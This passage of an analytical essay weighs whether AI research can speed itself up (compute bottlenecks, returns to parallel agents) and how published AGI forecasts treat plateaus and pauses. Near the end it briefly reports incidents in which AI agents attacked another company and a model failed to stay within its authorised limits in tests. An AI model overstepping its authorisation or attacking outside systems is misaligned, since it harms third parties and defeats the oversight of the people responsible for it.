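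METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, so even full access may not have been enough to estimate $r$.

### Whether AI labour can replace compute

How much a shortage of compute for experiments would hold back AI researchers depends on how well more thought can replace experiments. Economists describe this with an elasticity of substitution. It works like Tadepalli's $\sigma$, but applies to labour and compute instead of different tasks. If labour and compute matter equally at the start, and compute for experiments stays fixed, the usual formula gives these results:

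| How well labour replaces compute | Research effort with 10× the labour | Research effort with 1,000× the labour |
|---|---|---|
| Very well (elasticity 2.58) | 4.6× | 330× |
| Moderately (elasticity 1) | 3.2× | 32× |
| Poorly (elasticity 0.5) | 1.8× | 2× |
| Not at all (elasticity 0) | 1× | 1× |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, find that when the elasticity is above 1, the loop still accelerates if $r$ is above 1. When the elasticity is below 1, the loop fades unless ideas get easier to find as software improves, which they consider fairly implausible.

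At exactly 1, $r$ has to exceed 1 divided by labour's exponent. Greenblatt's formula for the pace of progress gives researchers an exponent of 0.55, so $r$ would have to exceed about 1.8. In OpenAI's survey, researchers would have given up 40% of their colleagues or 30% of their compute to keep their agents, which suggests an exponent of about 0.41 and would raise the minimum $r$ to about 2.4. Only one central estimate in the earlier table, Ho and Whitfill's for language models, exceeds 1.8, and none exceeds 2.4.

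Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing got much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. If labour and compute are good substitutes, companies should have greatly increased the compute they used per employee. They did, and the estimated elasticity was 2.58.

Counting experiments close in size to the leading models, instead of raw compute, reversed the result. Each operation had become cheaper, but the models had grown so much that an experiment near the size of the best one had become more expensive. This version gave an elasticity of about zero, meaning that extra researchers would not help without more large experiments.

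Neither result is reliable. The data consisted of only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and many of the wages were estimates. The paper also had no yearly figures for research compute, so it assumed that every company always used one third as much for research as for training. Epoch AI later estimated that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Assuming the wrong ratio would not bias the results if the true ratio was constant, but it could if the true ratio changed, especially in the version based on large experiments.

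AI researchers could choose experiments more carefully, stop failing ones early and learn more from small tests. Eth and Davidson add that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so companies could keep speeding them up on the same machines.

Whitfill and Wu's second model provides a reply. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for every run by a factor of ten, a company can run ten times as many experiments at today's scale. But its best AI model will also be equivalent to one ten times larger, and a test near that new scale will use as much compute as before. The dispute therefore depends on whether small tests can predict what works at large scale. The shortage of compute will matter less if AI gets better at making such predictions, and more if the best ideas look unimpressive in small networks, as the transformer's advantage partly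 did.

Companies can also buy more compute. Cunningham and colleagues describe a wider loop in which better AI brings in revenue, which pays for chips and data that improve AI further. This loop could sustain an acceleration even if the software loop alone were too weak. It would be slower, though, because companies have to build data centres and power supplies. It would end if they reached the limits on money or power described earlier.

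### Returns to parallel agents

Even with enough compute, a million AI researchers might not do a million times as much useful research. Ramez Naam, who had called the loop too weak in September, argued in a follow-up essay in October 2026 that parallel agents help finish work faster but do much less to help AI solve harder problems. In his view, the clearest evidence on larger teams shows gains that are logarithmic or weaker, meaning that each tenfold increase in agents adds no more than the previous one did. Such gains could not sustain the loop if each doubling of software quality required a fixed percentage more research.

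Models that predict an intelligence explosion assume much better returns. Naam points out that in Eth and Davidson's illustration, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. Alan Chan and colleagues assume that doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast, which means a $\lambda$ of about 1.4.

Naam contrasts these assumptions with figures from OpenAI, where researchers used 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If the number of experiments grows as a power of the number of tokens, the exponent is only about 0.1, so doubling experiments takes roughly a thousand times as many tokens.

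This comparison is weak evidence about the value of agents. A shortage of compute could have limited the number of experiments however good the agents were, and counting experiments leaves out the troubleshooting agents do. However, the researchers' extra compute may explain part of the increase. The figures show that a huge rise in AI activity can bring a small rise in one kind of output, but we can't calculate $\lambda$ from them.

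Copies of one model may also share its blind spots. Suppose that for half of all research problems, each attempt has a 10% chance of success, and that the other half are beyond the model. One agent solves 5% of the problems on average, ten solve 33%, and a hundred solve just under 50%. Only a better model would raise the success rate above 50%, however many agents were added.

Estimates of $r$ from human research may therefore be too high for AI. When a company hired more people, it usually gained different training and ideas as well as more hours. If useful research effort grows only with the square root of the number of copies, an $r$ of 1.26 falls to 0.63, and the loop slows instead of accelerating.

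Tadepalli objects to treating quantity as a replacement for quality. The standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's objection weakens the case for an explosion based on more copies of today's AI, but it also limits what Naam's evidence can show. If each generation of AI can do research that no number of its predecessors could, the returns to adding copies of one model will underestimate how much AI research can speed itself up.

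Research may also divide among agents better than a single hard problem does. A thousand agents can investigate a thousand separate ideas, and the returns will stay high until the agents run out of good ones. Naam admits that the experiments are imperfect and wishes there were more data. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run doesn't provide it, because nobody has published how far 100 or 1,000 agents would have got. Giving teams of different sizes the same set of unsolved AI research problems, with the same compute for experiments, would provide a much better estimate.

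## How published forecasts treat the chance of a plateau

Published dates for human-level AI range from 2027 to about 2050 and beyond, but hardly any forecasters give a probability that the current paradigm will plateau. They usually account for a plateau through a condition attached to the forecast or through the shape of a fitted curve. They also choose different milestones, so their dates can differ even when they agree about how AI will develop.

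The AI Futures Project revises its dates several times a year. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) gave separate medians for Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the project, and Eli Lifland, who forecasts there. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) focused on a "superhuman AI researcher", which a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The other dates below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers, and Metaculus, a public forecasting website.

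| Forecast | Date of answers | Milestone | Median | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Kokotajlo) | April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Unclear at the time |
| AI Futures Project (Lifland) | April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2030 | Unclear at the time |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | None |
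| AI Impacts | October 2023 | High-level machine intelligence | 2047 | No major disruption to science |
| Forecasting Research Institute (experts) | April–May 2026 | AGI | 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |

### What a conditional median leaves out

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it was that most panellists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. It then asked when they expected this, supposing that it happened. The median expert gave 80% for the first question and 2050 for the second, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The second answer leaves out every future without AGI this century, including one where AI plateaus and no successor arrives in time. Multiplying by 80% puts those futures back:

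| Year | Chance of AGI by then, if it arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

If the overall chance rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, it passes 50% in about 2057. The condition therefore makes the median seven or eight years earlier, which is much less than the gap between the panel's forecast and the AI Futures Project's.

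The remaining 20% includes the panel's probability of a ceiling as well as wars, bans, systems that cost more than five times as much as human labour, and a panel that can't agree on whether AGI has arrived. The 80% also allows for a ceiling on the current paradigm, because AGI built by any method counts. Someone who shared the doubts about scaling in AAAI's survey could still give AGI a 90% chance this century and expect a successor to the current paradigm in the 2060s.

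Multiplying the two medians also treats them as one person's answers. Suppose three experts give AGI a 50%, 80% and 95% chance of arriving before 2100. If it arrives by then, they give it a 50%, 20% and 90% chance of arriving by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%, but the experts' overall chances are 25%, 16% and 86%, with a median of 25%. The true figure for the panel could be well above or below 40%. This matters because *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts.

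AI Impacts has a less visible version of the same problem. Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve called a gamma distribution to each respondent's answers, then averaged the curves. Every gamma distribution eventually reaches 100%, so respondents who thought AI might never get there could only be counted as expecting a very long wait. Respondents also had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. AI Impacts' fourth survey collected answers in December 2024, before most of the progress in reasoning models. Its 56-year gap between forecasts for automating tasks and automating occupations probably reflects the wording of the questions more than expectations of a plateau.

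Metaculus attaches no such condition, and its forecasters can put probability beyond the last date on the scale, so a plateau can move its median. Definitions make a large difference here too. In July 2026, Metaculus listed a forecast of August 2028 for "weakly general AI", four years before its forecast for the first general AI system. The later milestone also requires an AI to assemble a complicated model car, which is outside professional office work.

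### A model without a ceiling on coding

The AI Futures Project allows for a slowdown, which is different from a ceiling on AI coding ability. It explained to a reader that compute and the human research workforce grow more slowly in the later years of its model, which pushes the later forecast dates further out.

The April forecast extended METR's time horizons to the task length an automated coder would need to handle. Nobody knows what that length is, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, weren't sure that any finite horizon would be enough. In August they added two more methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They gave uplift the most weight.

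In the simplest version of the uplift method, the part of the speedup above 1 grows exponentially. If $u_0$ is the present uplift and $d$ is the doubling time in months, uplift after $t$ months is

$$u(t) = 1 + (u_0 - 1)\,2^{t/d}$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. The part of the uplift above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Starting in August 2026, that would put the automated coder in May 2028.

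If AI could never do more than 90% of coding work, Amdahl's rule would limit uplift to 10, and the automated coder would never arrive. An uplift of 2 today is consistent with AI having such a limit or not having one. In the full model, the forecasters rule out the limit by assumption. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-curve, which they set to flatten above 100%, so it is still rising when it passes 100%. The AI Futures Project explains that a curve flattening at exactly 100% would always leave some important coding tasks to people, which its forecasters consider unrealistic. They may well be right, since programs can check so much of coding, but running the model more times can't test the assumption.

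Kokotajlo became more confident because all three methods gave similar dates. Their agreement is evidence against a mistake in any one method, but much weaker evidence against a ceiling, because each method extends a rising curve beyond the data and a ceiling on AI coding ability would flatten all three curves.

Brendan Halstead, another of the project's forecasters, comes closest to giving a probability of a stall. With his estimates, the August model produced a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. If he made the whole reduction to account for a ceiling that no successor overcame, it would imply an 11% to 14% chance of such a ceiling. He had other reasons too, including general doubts about what the model omits, so his actual probability of a ceiling on coding is presumably lower.

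His model can also show how a different view of the ceiling would change the dates. With a 30% chance of a ceiling and no successor, its 70% and 90% would become 49% and 63%. With a 50% chance, they would become 35% and 45%, so the median would move from before 2030 to after 2035. The shift could be larger for work that programs can't check, where a ceiling is more plausible.

Some differences between forecasts come from intuition rather than from ceilings or definitions. Asked why Kokotajlo and Lifland were two years apart, the AI Futures Project said intuition was the biggest difference outside the model's explicit parameters. Kokotajlo thought progress in coding agents pointed to an automated coder in 2027 or perhaps 2028, while Lifland felt it would take longer.

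A forecaster can also expect a slowdown and still give an early date. The essay *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that horizon growth will slow in 2026 or 2027 but still suggests a median of three years to AGI. In September 2026, more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Pachocki and Clark, wrote more cautiously that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, according to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study*. That projection describes what happens if the trend continues, so someone who puts the chance of a plateau at 50% could agree with it.

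### Errors in both directions

Forecasters have often underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, for a tournament. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

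The institute's newer panel has made similar mistakes. Murphy and colleagues reported in 2025 that its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Navier–Stokes result came in 2026. In the spring 2026 survey, experts expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 3.1 hours.

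*AI 2027*, by contrast, predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July. AI's contribution to software research was much further behind the scenario than the other measures were, partly because the forecasters had since lowered their estimate of its size at the scenario's start. Naam's comparison of the scenario with the records of OpenAI and Google suggests that it was even more optimistic about real work.

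Forecasters underestimated AI's progress in mathematics and other tasks that programs can check, while the best-known fast scenario overestimated how much AI would help with real work. The past underestimates are therefore a good reason to expect AI to pass the next program-checked test earlier than forecast, but they give little reason to rule out a ceiling on its professional judgement.

Some recent forecasts make separate predictions for different kinds of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AIs will have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. At 90% reliability, it predicts a time horizon of only hours or days on the same tasks.

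### Who changed their dates in November

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project forecast full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes much of the change to an expectation that AI will speed up research less before that point. METR's report on Anthropic attributed most of a doubling in pace to AI, which suggested that the project had overcorrected.

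Lifland and colleagues took the report to mean that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast, which would put the speedup five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, a speedup that large by November had less than a 4% chance. Kokotajlo had given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and Lifland's median was about 2030. Now all the forecasters involved thought such a researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

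They reached these dates in several ways. Extending the trend in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments, in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic staff's reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of their model that matched METR's estimate gives February 2027.

One objection to the first method is that research taste may not be a single ability. In August, Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on verifiable tasks, but models did much worse on METR's judgement tasks. If models' judgement keeps improving on verifiable tasks but levels off on others, extending the verifiable-task trend in a straight line will give a date that is too early.

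Keeping only the matching runs also means accepting METR's estimate as correct. Suppose the model was right to give a speedup this large a 4% chance, and that a report like METR's is eight times as likely if the speedup is real as if it isn't. The report then raises the chance from 4% to 25%, so the speedup is still unlikely. Lifland and colleagues could fairly answer that such a surprising report discredits the 4% itself. They looked for faults in the model that might explain the mismatch but came to no strong conclusions.

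Other forecasters changed their estimates less, or had already changed them. Cotra wrote that the report pointed to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz gave a somewhat less than 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and argued that people should have changed their forecasts months earlier. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Naam still expected slower progress because he gives more weight to records of real work.

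The number of people who changed their minds is weak evidence by itself, since most were reacting to the same report, and Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence in it. They also know each other well. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Cotra is married to Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member who gave some of the most alarming forecasts that month. It also reports a consensus, even among the people most worried about such risks, that the extreme ones were more likely a few years away than a few months.

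### Deliberate pauses

The November dates assume that nobody substantially slows AI down on purpose. Until August, the AI Futures Project hadn't settled whether its forecasts made this assumption. Its supplementary material implied that the forecasts allowed for government intervention, while some of its forecasters explicitly assumed none. It now forecasts what would happen if AI advanced as fast as is technically feasible.

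That makes its dates hard to compare with the Forecasting Research Institute's, which include the chance of a ban or a pause. If a forecaster gives a 60% chance of some milestone by the end of 2027 without a slowdown, and a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it, the overall chance is 42%. Part of the gap between the two groups' forecasts may therefore come from whether they include the chance of a slowdown. The politics of a slowdown are unsettled. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a voluntary slowdown, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it.

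Companies held back some training and releases in 2026. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models with tools after another incident. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the gap in public releases was short.

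If companies waited longer to release their models, progress could appear to plateau. Suppose a company's best internal model gains 15 points a year on a capability index, but the company releases nothing for eight months. Its public score would stay flat while its internal score rose by 10 points. This is already a mild problem with Anthropic's record, where the acceleration METR measured is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

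If a company has been withholding models, its next release should show a jump in scores, which would not happen at a ceiling. A pause in training is harder to tell from a ceiling because internal scores also go flat, and outsiders have to wait until training resumes to see whether the old rate of progress returns. The 2026 pauses mainly affected reinforcement learning and tool use. A longer pause of that kind would probably first slow gains on long agent tasks, where many sceptics expect the current paradigm to fail.

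A pause would also make some forecasts impossible to score. If companies stopped for a year and no superhuman AI researcher appeared in 2027, Lifland and colleagues could say that their forecast's condition had not been met, and a sceptic could say that AI had been about to stall anyway. Companies could narrow that dispute by publishing the dates and scores of their internal models, what they paused, and for how long.
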